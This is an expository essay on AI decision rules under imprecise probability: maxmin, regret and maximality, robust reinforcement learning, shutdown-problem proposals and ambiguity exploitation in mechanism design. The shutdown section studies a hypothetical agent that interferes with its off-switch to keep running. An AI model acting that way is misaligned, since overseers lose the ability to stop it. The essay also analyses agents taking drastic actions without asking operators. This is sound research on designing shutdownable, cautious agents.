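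Readers can also accept the reasoning and reject a premise. In the working-paper version of his article, Pettigrew expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a refutation of longtermist values or of consequentialist ethics, and he remains agnostic about which conclusion to draw. AI designers have a narrower reason to worry. If a modest and reasonable-looking aversion to bad outcomes can make extinction preferable under some assumptions, aversion to bad outcomes is not enough to keep a powerful agent from extreme acts.

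### Baselines, regret and asking

The simplest remedy is to apply maxmin to each option's gain or loss relative to a baseline. With waiting as the baseline, cutting gains 1,000p − 100, which could be as low as −99, so the agent waits. The table compares this with other rules.

| Rule, with p between 0.001 and 0.2 | Wait or cut | Asking also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Cut | Ask |
| Maxmin on the gain over waiting | Wait | Wait |
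| Smallest maximum regret | Cut, narrowly | Ask |
| Maximality | Either | Wait or ask |
| Maxmin with p capped at 0.05 | Wait | Ask |

The baseline always gains zero over itself, so the agent leaves it only for an option that is at least as good under every distribution. This is close to the status quo rule, and it works only if the baseline is safe. With waiting as the baseline, the agent wouldn't ask, because asking could leave it 4.3 worse off. If the range ran from 0.09 to 1, it would still refuse to cut, because cutting might turn out 10 worse than waiting, even though waiting might lose 1,000. If cutting were the baseline, the agent would cut.

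Finding the policy that gains the most over a baseline is also hard when an agent makes many decisions in sequence. Petrik and colleagues showed in 2016 that this problem is NP-hard for a standard kind of uncertainty set, as Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues report in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*. Petrik and colleagues therefore used an approximation that lowers rewards where the agent is uncertain.

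A gentler version uses the worst case as a constraint. One method in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves ordinary performance at each training step without letting worst-case performance fall below its current level. In the grid example with a best guess of 0.01, an agent using this method would switch to asking, regardless of whether its current policy was to wait or to cut. If it couldn't ask, it would keep its current policy, so its choice would again depend on where it started.

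Minimizing maximum regret does not require a baseline. An option's regret under a distribution is how far its expected value falls short of the best option's. Waiting has a maximum regret of 100, when p is 0.2, and cutting has a maximum regret of 99, when p is 0.001, so an agent with only these two options cuts. With two options, the rule gives the same choice as setting p to the midpoint of its range, which here is 0.1005, just above the break-even point. If the agent can also ask, it does, because asking has a maximum regret of only 4.3. It would keep asking until the top of the range passed 0.66, whereas a maxmin agent would switch to cutting at 0.32.

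Regret is therefore less prone to drastic action than maxmin here, but an extra option can change how the agent ranks the others. If p lies between 0.001 and 0.15, the agent prefers waiting to cutting when those are its only options. If it can also ask the operator, the maximum regret of waiting rises from 50 to 101, above the 99 for cutting. An agent that ranked its options in advance and then found it could not reach the operator would cut, though it would have waited if asking had never been an option.

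Comparing options by their maximum regret also gives little guidance when almost anything is possible, because every option's maximum regret is then large. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* measures safety by worst-case regret and proves a no-free-lunch theorem for agents whose reward signal may be wrong. Even under strong simplifying assumptions, a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the errors can suffer nearly the largest possible regret.

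Asking by default is the most attractive remedy in the grid example, but whether it works depends on how much harm a delay would cause. A maxmin agent would cut without asking if a delay caused a loss of more than 480 when the alarm was real. A designer could instead impose a fixed rule that the agent must ask before any drastic step. That would prevent many needless cuts but lead to serious losses in real emergencies. The designer would also have to choose another baseline for what the agent does if nobody answers.

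### How much pessimism is too much

The remaining remedy is to limit the credal set. Capping p at 0.05 makes the maxmin agent wait, but only because someone has decided to ignore higher probabilities. Hill suggests using larger sets for higher-stakes decisions, which would work against the cap. A larger possible blackout would widen the range of p and make the agent cut more readily.

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning often include every distribution within a fixed KL divergence of a best estimate. If the best estimate of p, the probability that the alarm is real, is 0.01, a limit of 0.15 nats already allows p to exceed 0.1, so the agent cuts. A limit of about 4.6 nats allows p to be 1. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that once the limit reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability of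 any transition, the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on the worst possible next state. The agent then plans for the worst possible path, whatever the exact probabilities are.

Heger's worst-case Q-learning, an early method from 1994, records the worst result observed for each action in each state. In the slides *Risk Aware RL* (2018), Tosatto calls it too pessimistic, and Cohen and Hutter report that Gaskett (2003) found such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Gaskett's compromise values the next state as a weighted average of the values of its best and worst actions. Tosatto notes that this does not truly optimize the worst case but works better in practice. García and Fernández (2015) class both methods as responses to chance in the environment, so they are evidence about ambiguity aversion only in the extreme case where it coincides with aversion to chance.

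More recent evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. An agent that acts on its unadjusted estimates tends to choose actions that look good only because the dataset contains little information about them. Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the resulting policy avoids actions that the dataset covers poorly, even if their true value is high.

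Some pessimism can be essential here. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a method without pessimism scored 24.7%, while two pessimistic methods scored about 92%. Plain imitation of the recorded behaviour did slightly better, at 96.8%, but that behaviour was already good, which favours imitation.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows how penalising uncertainty can harm an agent's performance when the recorded behaviour is poor. In a toy problem, the data cover only one arm of a two-armed slot machine, and that arm pays half the time. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, the agent pulls that arm forever, even if the other always pays. A Bayesian agent briefly tries the other arm and keeps pulling it if it is better.

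They then added penalties of increasing strength to their Bayesian agent on simulated robot tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, first benchmark | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, second benchmark | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
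| Finding a way through a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered the average score on every benchmark, but the comparison is biased towards the agent without a penalty because the researchers had tuned the other settings without one. Some tasks also gained a great deal from a penalty, which raised the score on one hopping dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. The best conservative methods by other researchers scored somewhat higher on the two walking benchmarks, at 83.6 and 73.3. The results are much stronger evidence against heavy pessimism than against pessimism in general.

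Chen and colleagues' benchmark supports the same conclusion. Robust methods outscored standard ones on average at every level of disturbance, by 10.3 points when conditions changed least and 5.1 when they changed most. However, many of these methods simply train under varied conditions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of worst-case reasoning. The agents in *Learning to Be Cautious* come closer to using it. They sample several reward functions that fit their experience and prepare for the worst few. They behaved cautiously in every task without task-specific safety information, even where the cautious action was not obvious.

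Cohen and Hutter expect that even a 99% pessimistic agent would outperform a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. But their safety theorem can require pessimism far beyond 99%, and none of these experiments tests pessimism near that level.

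## Arguments about indecision and arbitrary choice

Maximality often permits more than one option, though it doesn't force an agent to take drastic precautions, as maxmin can. In the grid example, it permitted both waiting and asking the operator. It permits more options as the credal set widens, and critics say that an agent with a wide set will either fail to act or choose arbitrarily.

### How the range widens

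Small uncertainties accumulate along a chain of causes. Suppose an agent estimates a project's benefit by multiplying the effects of several links, and its best estimate is 10. It knows each link's effect only to within a factor of 1.25 in either direction. The alternative is certain to be worth 5. With three links, the project is worth between 5.1 and 19.5, so it is better under every distribution. With four links, it is worth between 4.1 and 24.4, and maximality permits either choice. With ten, the range runs from 1.1 to 93. The range grows this fast because the set includes distributions under which every link has its smallest effect at once. An agent with good reason to treat the errors as independent could expect many of them to cancel.

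Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that over a long enough chain of effects, people may not even know whether an action does more good than harm. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a seriously ill child's wish. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it achieves as much good as averting a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. The direct benefits clearly favour the nets. But saving children's lives may raise the population, or lower it if parents respond by having fewer children, and a larger population could strain the environment or speed up innovation. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

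Maximality therefore permits giving to Make-A-Wish if the credal set contains even one distribution under which the nets raise the risk very slightly compared with the wishes. The argument rests largely on intuition, and Mogensen admits that nobody can prove the set must include such a distribution, because philosophers have no settled account of how wide a range of distributions a given body of evidence supports.

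DiGiovanni holds a similar view about the distant effects of our actions, but thinks everyday choices are usually much easier. People can be confident that a sandwich will not kill them, because they understand the physical processes involved and have a long record of eating safely. They have neither advantage when predicting how a policy will affect the development of superintelligence. If this is right, an agent that runs a power grid might have a narrow enough range of probabilities to act on, while maximality might rule out almost none of the options for an agent told to maximize total welfare.

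In reply to a critic, DiGiovanni accepted that expected total welfare may not settle even whether to torture one's own family, and said that other norms, such as conscience, forbid it. People already have such norms, but the designer of an agent that follows maximality would have to add them, because the rule alone might permit atrocities.

### Whether the ranges are too wide

This predicament is often called complex cluelessness. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) treats it as a case of fragile credence, in which the agent has a single best estimate that new evidence could easily change. Such an agent can still choose the option with the highest expected value. Mogensen calls this kind of response naive because the evidence may not support any particular estimate.

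Another critic compares the problem to judging by hand which of two nearly identical rocks is heavier. The answer feels arbitrary, but a good enough scale would settle it, so the critic recommends treating the rocks as practically equal and measuring them if the difference matters. DiGiovanni replies that doing research is also an action with unclear long-run effects. This reply is fair for an agent concerned with the whole future, but much weaker for one with a limited task, which can usually tell whether a measurement is worth making. In *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, Buhler (2025) objects instead that Mogensen understates the uncertainty and so makes the argument easier to resist.

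A more practical difficulty is deciding which distributions to include in the set. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept that the set's boundary is vague, and *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that what maximality permits can therefore depend on whether the agent happens to include an extreme distribution. Suppose 999 distributions favour one option and a single outlier favours another. Maximality permits both, just as it would if the distributions were evenly split. If the agent drops the outlier, maximality permits only the first option. Weighting the distributions by plausibility would avoid this, but an agent that maximized the weighted average would be a precise Bayesian again.

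### Elga's two bets

Permitting either choice causes a further problem when choices come in sequence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines an agent that knows it will be offered two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent values every dollar equally, its credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and it will learn nothing between the two offers.

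| Bets taken | Expected value if H has probability 0.1 | If 0.45 | If 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | $12.50 | $3.75 | −$5 |
| B only | −$7.50 | $1.25 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Either bet alone could have a negative expected value, so maximality permits the agent to refuse A and then refuse B. But refusing both gives up a guaranteed $5. A precise agent never refuses both, because it takes A if its credence is below 0.6 and B if its credence is above 0.4, and every credence meets at least one of these conditions. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have precise credences.

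The conclusion depends on the premise that refusing both bets is irrational, and Elga offers no further argument for that premise. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already accepted that a rational agent might refuse both. His position may be reasonable as a view about rationality, but a company would still not want its purchasing agent to turn down a guaranteed gain.

Mogensen explains that a maxmin agent can avoid the loss by thinking ahead. If it already has A, adding B replaces a worst case of −$5 with a certain $5, so it will take B. If it has refused A, it will refuse B, because B's worst case is −$7.50. The agent's first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, and it takes A. A maxmin agent that judged each bet separately would refuse both.

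In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler objects that Elga values the bets separately, although A's value depends on whether the agent will later take B. Chandler proves that at least one well-known rule for imprecise credences satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, while the most permissive rules violate even the weaker version. Under maximality, foresight alone doesn't stop an agent from refusing both bets, because an agent that is certain it will refuse B compares taking A with taking neither bet, and may refuse A too.

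Maximality rules out refusing both bets if the agent applies it to whole plans, because taking both is $5 better than taking neither under every distribution. The agent then has to keep to its plan, because if it plans to take only B, refuses A and then reconsiders from scratch, it may refuse B too.

Sarah Moss proposes a different solution, which *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) develops. An agent with imprecise credences must identify with one precise credence in its range whenever it acts, though it may identify with another later. Lennertz takes identifying with a credence to mean accepting, for the purpose of reasoning, that the probability has that value. An agent that identifies with the same credence throughout never refuses both of Elga's bets.

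Moss thinks changing your mind between choices can be rational even if it leaves you worse off. In her example, your elderly mother will move in either with you or with your sister in a distant city, and you can't tell which would make her happier. One day you think she would be happier with you, so you refuse to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 frequent flyer miles. The next day, with no new evidence, you lean towards your sister and refuse to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Neither refusal seems foolish, even though accepting both trades would have gained you a ticket.

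Elga's bets come in quick succession, and Moss argues that people usually can't switch that quickly from identifying with one credence to identifying with another. Software doesn't have this limit and could use a new distribution for every decision. To get the benefit of Moss's solution, a designer would have to make the agent keep the same distribution for related choices.

### Ways to break ties

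An agent needs a further rule to choose among the options that maximality permits. The table shows how agents with different rules of this kind respond to Elga's bets and how well an observer could predict their choices.

| Tie-breaking rule | Result in Elga's case | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin for each bet | Refuses both a quarter of the time | Only the frequencies are predictable |
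| Keep the status quo | Always refuses both | High, if the observer knows the default |
| Draw one distribution at random and keep it | Never refuses both | Low before the draw, high afterwards |
| Always use the distribution that gives H a probability of 0.45 | Always takes both | High, if the observer knows the distribution |
| Ask a person before each bet | Depends on the answers | Depends on the person |

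Tossing a coin is the riskiest of these ways of choosing for a safety-critical agent, because maximality can permit an untried action that is catastrophic under one distribution. If the agent tosses a coin between such an action and a familiar one in each of ten decisions, it has a 99.9% chance of trying the untried action at least once.

The status quo rule avoids that if the familiar action is the default, but whoever sets the default decides many of the agent's choices. The rule can also stop the agent from finishing a plan. If the agent plans to take both of Elga's bets but reconsiders after taking A, it won't add B, because under some distributions holding both is no better than holding A alone.

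Always breaking ties with the same distribution from the credal set makes an agent's choices consistent, but it makes the rest of the set irrelevant. An option that is best under one distribution in the set can't be worse than another option under all of them, so maximality always permits it. The agent therefore acts exactly like a precise Bayesian with that distribution. Elga makes a related objection to evaluating bets at the midpoint of the range. If the evidence doesn't support a credence of exactly 45% in H, it would be strange if the same evidence required the agent to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45.

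The credal set is still useful to an agent that can ask a person, because the agent can ask when the set's members rank the options differently. But an agent with a wide set would ask constantly, and the person may find the options just as hard to compare. If the person answers differently on Monday and Tuesday, the agent could end up refusing both of Elga's bets. The agent would avoid this by asking about the whole plan instead of one bet at a time.

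### When evidence doesn't narrow the set

Indecision matters more because it can persist after the agent has gathered evidence. If some probability functions in a credal set assign probability 1 to one hypothesis, updating never changes that, as in the urn example. A set can also fail to narrow even if every function in it responds to the evidence.

Suppose each member starts with a guess m about a coin's probability of heads, held as firmly as if it came from s earlier tosses. After n tosses with h heads, the member's probability of heads is

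(sm + h) / (s + n).

If s is 2 for every member and the guesses cover everything between 0 and 1, the range has a width of 2/(2 + n), which is 2 percentage points after 98 tosses. If s can be as large as 1,000, 98 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails still leave a range from about 4.5% to 95.5%. If s has no upper limit, the range never narrows, which is another form of belief inertia. However much evidence arrives, some members have an s so large that the evidence barely changes their estimates.

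Extreme stubbornness is easy to exclude, but Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis report in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* that imprecise learners can do worse than precise ones even without it. They simulated players betting on a coin of unknown bias. Each test had 1,000 games, and the players saw four new tosses before each one. In every game, a number δ between 0 and 1 set the odds. A bet on heads won 1 − δ or lost δ, a bet on tails won δ or lost 1 − δ, and abstaining paid nothing. The precise player began with a uniform prior over the coin's bias and maximized its expected winnings. The imprecise players had a set of priors, some favouring heads and others tails, and used nine decision rules.

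The precise player won significantly more on average. It consistently beat the imprecise players when the coin was strongly biased, and at other biases some of them matched it but none did better. It was also better at avoiding net losses, which is more surprising because supporters of imprecise credences often recommend them for caution. The imprecise players were slower to use small samples. They more often bet wrongly or abstained, and those that abstained had fewer winnings to offset their later losses.

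The payoffs help to explain the pattern, because a player that abstains misses more expected value on average when the coin is strongly biased. If the probability of heads is p, a bet on heads has an expected value of p − δ and a bet on tails has one of δ − p. A maxmin player abstains whenever δ falls inside its range for p. If δ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, a player that always abstained would miss an average of 0.41 per game when p is 0.9, compared with 0.25 when the coin is fair.

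Radzvilas and colleagues conclude that representing ambiguity more fully leads to worse decisions, at least in some problems. The designer of a practical AI system might therefore prefer precise credences. But the test favoured the precise player in ways that matter for safety. Its model of the coin was correct, no bet could lose more than 1, and a player could recover from early mistakes over hundreds of games. The results are good evidence about how much caution hurts performance in repeated, low-stakes decisions, but they don't show how either kind of agent would handle a false model or an irreversible loss.

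### Gaps in preference

Some AI safety researchers want an agent's rankings to have certain gaps, usually gaps in preference rather than belief. An agent with a gap in belief may know exactly how much it values each outcome but not how likely the outcomes are. If someone tells it how many balls in Ellsberg's urn are black, it can rank the red and black tickets. A gap in preference remains even when the agent knows what each option will bring. For example, a customer service manager might still be unable to rank a refund that saves money against one that follows company policy.

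Benavoli and colleagues want AI systems to allow for such gaps in the people they assist. Suppose a person has two values, and one option scores 10 on the first and 2 on the second, while another scores 4 and 9. The person prefers the first option only if the first value gets more than about 54% of the weight. If the weight varies from day to day, so will the person's choice when they are forced to make one. A robot that treats this variation as error and is certain what the person wants never defers to them.

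Letting the person answer that the options are incomparable removes this false sign of irrationality. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is clearly better. This is weaker than their result for people with complete preferences, where deferring to a rational person is always optimal if the robot is uncertain. They don't specify what the robot should do when its actions are incomparable, so a designer would still need a rule that favours deferring in those cases.

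Benavoli and colleagues point out that the robot can discover such gaps through ordinary, precise Bayesian learning.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a solution to the shutdown problem that doesn't rely on gaps. They want an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the instruction, and otherwise does its job well. Their agent uses a lexicographic ranking, comparing options first by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considering its tasks only to break ties. Giving the agent a large bonus for obeying wouldn't be enough, because other tasks could outweigh it. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 30, four unfinished tasks are worth more than obeying. An infinite bonus would leave the agent unable to compare tasks, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 7.

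This gives obedience absolute priority without making the agent useless, at least when the agent knows which actions are obedient. It is harder to apply to rules when the consequences of actions are uncertain. In the paper's example, an agent that gave the same priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive anywhere, since any journey has some chance of killing someone. How to implement the ranking in a real system remains future work.

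The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes leaving a gap in the agent's own preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem behind the proposal. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it, and cause the button to be pressed if it has the opposite preference. For example, suppose an agent values carrying on at 10 and being shut down at 0. If it leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability 0.5, but the agent can interfere and reduce that probability to 0.1. Interfering has an expected value of 9, compared with 5 for leaving the button alone.

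Thornley's remedy is an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. It prefers collecting three coins in ten steps to two in ten steps, but has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one. Thornley hopes such an agent won't give up anything to delay or hasten its shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds (small simulated mazes) to choose randomly between trajectory lengths while still pursuing their goals within each length. According to Thorstad, later experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026) achieved near-optimal results in gridworlds.

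Thorstad objects that methods of this kind impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. For example, an agent with no preference about when it stops might do nothing to prevent an accidental interruption halfway through a job. Lennertz, discussing work by Bradley and Steele, notes that gaps in preference can also lead an agent to refuse a pair of trades that would together leave it better off. Thorstad also questions whether the gap is necessary. The theorem assumes that the agent cares about what follows from tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. An agent that did care about the tampering could escape the result.

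A wide credal set would be a poor substitute for the preferential gap that Thornley wants. If an agent couldn't compare shutting down with carrying on only because it didn't know what would happen next, new evidence could give it a preference between them, and so a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

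## Game-theoretic models of how others exploit ambiguity aversion

New evidence can widen an agent's credal set instead of narrowing it, an effect called dilation. Dilation can make an agent abandon a plan it had good reason to follow, so anyone who controls what the agent learns has some control over what it does. Since the early 2010s, economists have built models in which one party deliberately creates ambiguity because the other dislikes it.

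### When learning widens the set

*Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (Bose and Renou 2011; journal version 2014) gives an example of how this happens. The version here replaces the paper's symbols with colours and letters and triples its payoffs. An urn holds 60 blue balls and 30 green ones. Either all the blue balls are marked X and all the green ones Y, or the reverse, and the agent has no idea which. Someone draws a ball. Bet A pays 6 on blue and 3 on green, and bet B pays 9 on blue and nothing on green.

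The probability of blue is 2/3 under both arrangements, so A is worth 5, B is worth 6, and a maxmin agent prefers B. Now suppose the agent sees an X on the ball before it chooses. The ball is certainly blue if X marks the blue balls, and certainly green if X marks the green ones. An agent that updates each distribution separately goes from a probability of exactly 2/3 for blue to a set containing 0 and 1. The worst case is now 3 for A and 0 for B, so the agent takes A. It would also take A if it saw a Y.

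| Plan, judged before the draw | Value if X marks blue | Value if X marks green | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| B whatever the letter | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A whatever the letter | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A on X, B on Y | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| B on X, A on Y | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Before the draw, the agent's best plan is to take B whatever the letter is. If it looks at the letter, it will take A instead. An agent that foresees this will pay up to 1 to avoid looking.

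An agent that doesn't foresee this can lose more. Suppose it starts with A and pays a dealer 0.90 to exchange A for B. The dealer then shows it the letter, and the agent pays 2.90 to change back to A. It has lost 3.80 and holds the bet it started with, whichever letter came up.

An agent with precise credences would not pay to avoid free information in a case like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that, roughly, new information has positive expected value, and notes that dilation partly undermines it. The philosopher Roger White regards dilation as a sign that imprecise credences are defective. He argues that if an agent knows its credence will spread out whatever it learns, its credence should already be spread out.

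Defenders reply that the probability functions in the credal set all give the colour the same probability and differ only in how they relate the letter to the colour, so each one updates sensibly on the letter. This is a fair defence of the agent's beliefs, but the dealer can still exploit the agent.

### Ambiguous mechanisms

Bose and Renou devised the urn to explain a problem in mechanism design, the study of rules that lead people with private information to act as a designer wants. Two players each know their own type but not the other's, and the designer wants to choose an outcome that depends on both types. A player of the first type believes that the other player has the same type with probability 2/3. In the urn's units, telling the truth (bet A) is worth 5 to this player and lying (bet B) is worth 6, so no ordinary mechanism can get honest reports.

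The designer therefore adds a round of messages before the reports. Each player tells an intermediary its type and receives the message X or Y, which encodes the other player's type in one of two opposite codes. The players know both codes but not which one the intermediary uses. They update each distribution separately, so their beliefs about the other player's type dilate to 0 and 1, and reporting truthfully now has the better worst case.

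This device lets the designer achieve outcomes that no precise scheme can. Bose and Renou show that in the standard problem of a monopolist that doesn't know how much its customers value a product, the device lets the seller take the whole gain from trade. They also find that it works only if the players are dynamically inconsistent, meaning roughly that their preferences after a message conflict with the plan they preferred at the outset. The players in their model foresee their later choices but cannot commit to different ones.

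*The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms* (di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2017) studies a seller who makes the terms of a sale ambiguous. Only the buyer knows what the object is worth to it. The seller commits to a rule that turns the buyer's reported value into an outcome, but hides some of the rule's features, so the buyer faces a set of possible rules. A maxmin buyer judges each report by the rule that is worst for that report, so the seller can discourage a false report by including one rule that punishes it. The buyer learns nothing between reading the terms and making its report, so the result does not depend on how it updates, and an agent with perfectly consistent plans is still vulnerable to this tactic.

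In a 2012 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues proved that if the buyer has N possible valuations, the smallest optimal set contains N − 1 rules. With two valuations, the set contains only one rule, so the seller gains nothing from ambiguity. As the number of valuations grows and each becomes less likely, the seller's share of the surplus rises, and in the limit the seller takes all of it. Suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the object costs the seller nothing. The best fixed price is 50, which half of buyers accept, so the seller earns 25 on average. A seller that took the whole surplus would earn 50 on average.

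### Ambiguous persuasion

In models of persuasion, a sender designs a test or study and commits to publishing the result, and a receiver then acts on it. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants a doctor to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheap generic. The company and the doctor start with the same beliefs, and neither knows whether the generic works.

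Suppose an effective treatment is worth 10 and an ineffective one is worth 0. The brand-name drug always works but costs 6 more than the generic, which fails with probability 0.3. Without further information, the generic is worth 7 to the doctor and the brand-name drug is worth 4.

A precise study can change the doctor's choice about half the time. The company's best design always reports "ineffective" when the generic fails, and sometimes when the generic works. The doctor follows such a report only if it raises the probability of failure to at least 0.6. Since that probability starts at 0.3, the report can appear at most half the time.

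With an ambiguous study, the company persuades the doctor every time. It prepares two perfectly accurate studies that use opposite codes, so the message that means "effective" in one means "ineffective" in the other. A third party picks one of the studies by drawing from an urn of unknown composition. After either message, a doctor who updates each distribution separately can't rule out that the generic is certain to fail. The generic's worst-case value is then 0, so the doctor prescribes the brand-name drug, worth 4, and would have done better to ignore the study. In practice, a company might achieve something similar by reporting data while staying vague about how it produced them.

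The sender in this model also follows maxmin, so ambiguity can be a problem for it too. Beauchêne and colleagues show that the sender can protect itself with synonyms, which are different messages that leave the receiver with the same set of beliefs. The sender can arrange them so that its payoff is nearly the same whichever study the third party picks.

A receiver that refuses to listen when listening would make it worse off is only partly protected. If the best precise study would benefit the receiver, a sender that gains from ambiguity can blend that study with an ambiguous one. The receiver then still finds it worthwhile to listen, and the sender does better than it could with any precise study.

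### Ambiguous contracts

*Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) studies an employer who sees the results of a job but not the effort behind them. Both sides know what each action costs the worker and how likely it is to produce each result. The worker follows maxmin and acts before learning anything about the contract's hidden terms, so again the worker does no updating.

In one example, a job can succeed in two ways, each worth 2 to the employer. Thorough work costs the worker 0.75 and always succeeds, with each kind of success equally likely. Two shortcuts cost 0.25 each. One produces the first kind of success half the time, the other produces the second kind half the time, and both otherwise produce nothing.

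| Worker's choice | Profit if any success pays 1 | Profit if only kind 1 pays 1.5 | Profit if only kind 2 pays 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough work | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut to kind 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Shortcut to kind 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss between shortcuts | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The best precise contract pays the worker 1 for any success. The worker is then willing to work thoroughly, and the employer keeps 1. An ambiguous contract pays 1.5 for one kind of success without specifying which. Either shortcut could now lose the worker 0.25, so if the worker cannot randomize, thorough work has the best worst case of the three options. The worker's average pay falls to 0.75, which only covers the cost of thorough work, and the employer keeps 1.25.

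The employer's gain can be arbitrarily large, but if no result of the job can cost the employer anything, an ambiguous contract can earn at most n − 1 times as much as the best precise one, where n is the number of actions open to the worker, including doing nothing. Ambiguity can also benefit the worker. In another of the paper's examples, it raises the employer's payoff from 3 to 4 and the worker's from 0 to 0.2. A precise contract could also get the worker to take the most productive action, but the employer would have to pay too much for it to be worthwhile. Ambiguity reduces the payment needed.

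One defence is to insist on a contract that pays a fixed share of the value produced. If the worker doesn't know the share, the lowest possible share is the worst case for every action, so the employer gains nothing over offering that share openly. Dütting and colleagues prove that a class of contracts gives this protection exactly when, for any two contracts in the class, one pays at least as much as the other for every result. The protection is lost if contracts can combine any base payment with any share, because one contract can then pay more than another for poor results but less for good ones.

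### Hedging and commitment

The worker can also toss a coin to choose between the two shortcuts, which guarantees an average profit of 0.125 under either payment rule. Thorough work yields zero profit, so the ambiguous contract no longer gives the worker a reason to do it. Dütting and colleagues prove that if the worker can randomize in this way, ambiguity never earns the employer more than a precise contract.

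This defence works only if the worker follows the result of the coin flip. After the flip, the chosen shortcut has a worst case of −0.25, while thorough work has a worst case of 0. A worker who reconsiders at that point will switch to thorough work, and the employer will regain the advantage.

Keeping to a plan also protects against ambiguous persuasion. Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, proved that the sender gains nothing from ambiguity if both sender and receiver follow maxmin and the receiver carries out the plan that was best at the outset. In the drug example, always prescribing the generic is worth 7 whichever study the third party picks, and always prescribing the brand-name drug is worth 4. A doctor who plans ahead therefore prescribes the generic and ignores the messages.

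Cheng's proof covers every game of this kind. A plan with the best worst case over a set of studies is also a best response to some single study in the set, so the sender could have used that study alone and done at least as well by its own worst-case standard.

An agent can achieve this consistency with the infra-Bayesian update, which takes into account what the agent would have earned had it seen the other letter. In the urn example, the agent then stays with bet B. Bose and Renou discuss another approach, from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, which enlarges the agent's initial credal set until no message can reverse a plan.

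In the urn, the enlarged set gives blue a probability of either 2/3 or 1/3. The worst case is then 4 for A and 3 for B, so the agent chooses A from the beginning. The agent is consistent, but the designer can now get A without a trick, and the agent ignores its knowledge that 60 of the 90 balls are blue. For an agent that might face people like the dealer, the infra-Bayesian approach seems clearly better.

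Cheng found games in which a sender less averse to ambiguity than the receiver profits even when the receiver plans ahead. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) studies receivers that plan ahead but are less extreme than maxmin. These receivers average over the possible tests with a penalty for spread, as Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005.

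In their example, a regulator designs a stress test for banks. An investor chooses among two productive investments and a speculative one that the regulator wants to prevent. If the investor follows the test's recommendations, a fully informative test is worth 1.5 to both the regulator and the investor, and an uninformative one is worth 0.5. But if the investor were sure the test was informative, a bad result would lead it to speculate. The best precise test therefore behaves like the informative one three quarters of the time, and is worth 1.25 to both.

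An ambiguity-averse investor acts as if the uninformative test, which is worse for it, were more likely than it is. The regulator can therefore use the informative test more than three quarters of the time without causing speculation. If the investor's aversion triples the odds it gives to the uninformative test, the regulator can use the informative one 90% of the time, which raises the regulator's payoff to 1.4. The investor's payoff also rises, to about 1.33, even after a standard exponential penalty for spread.

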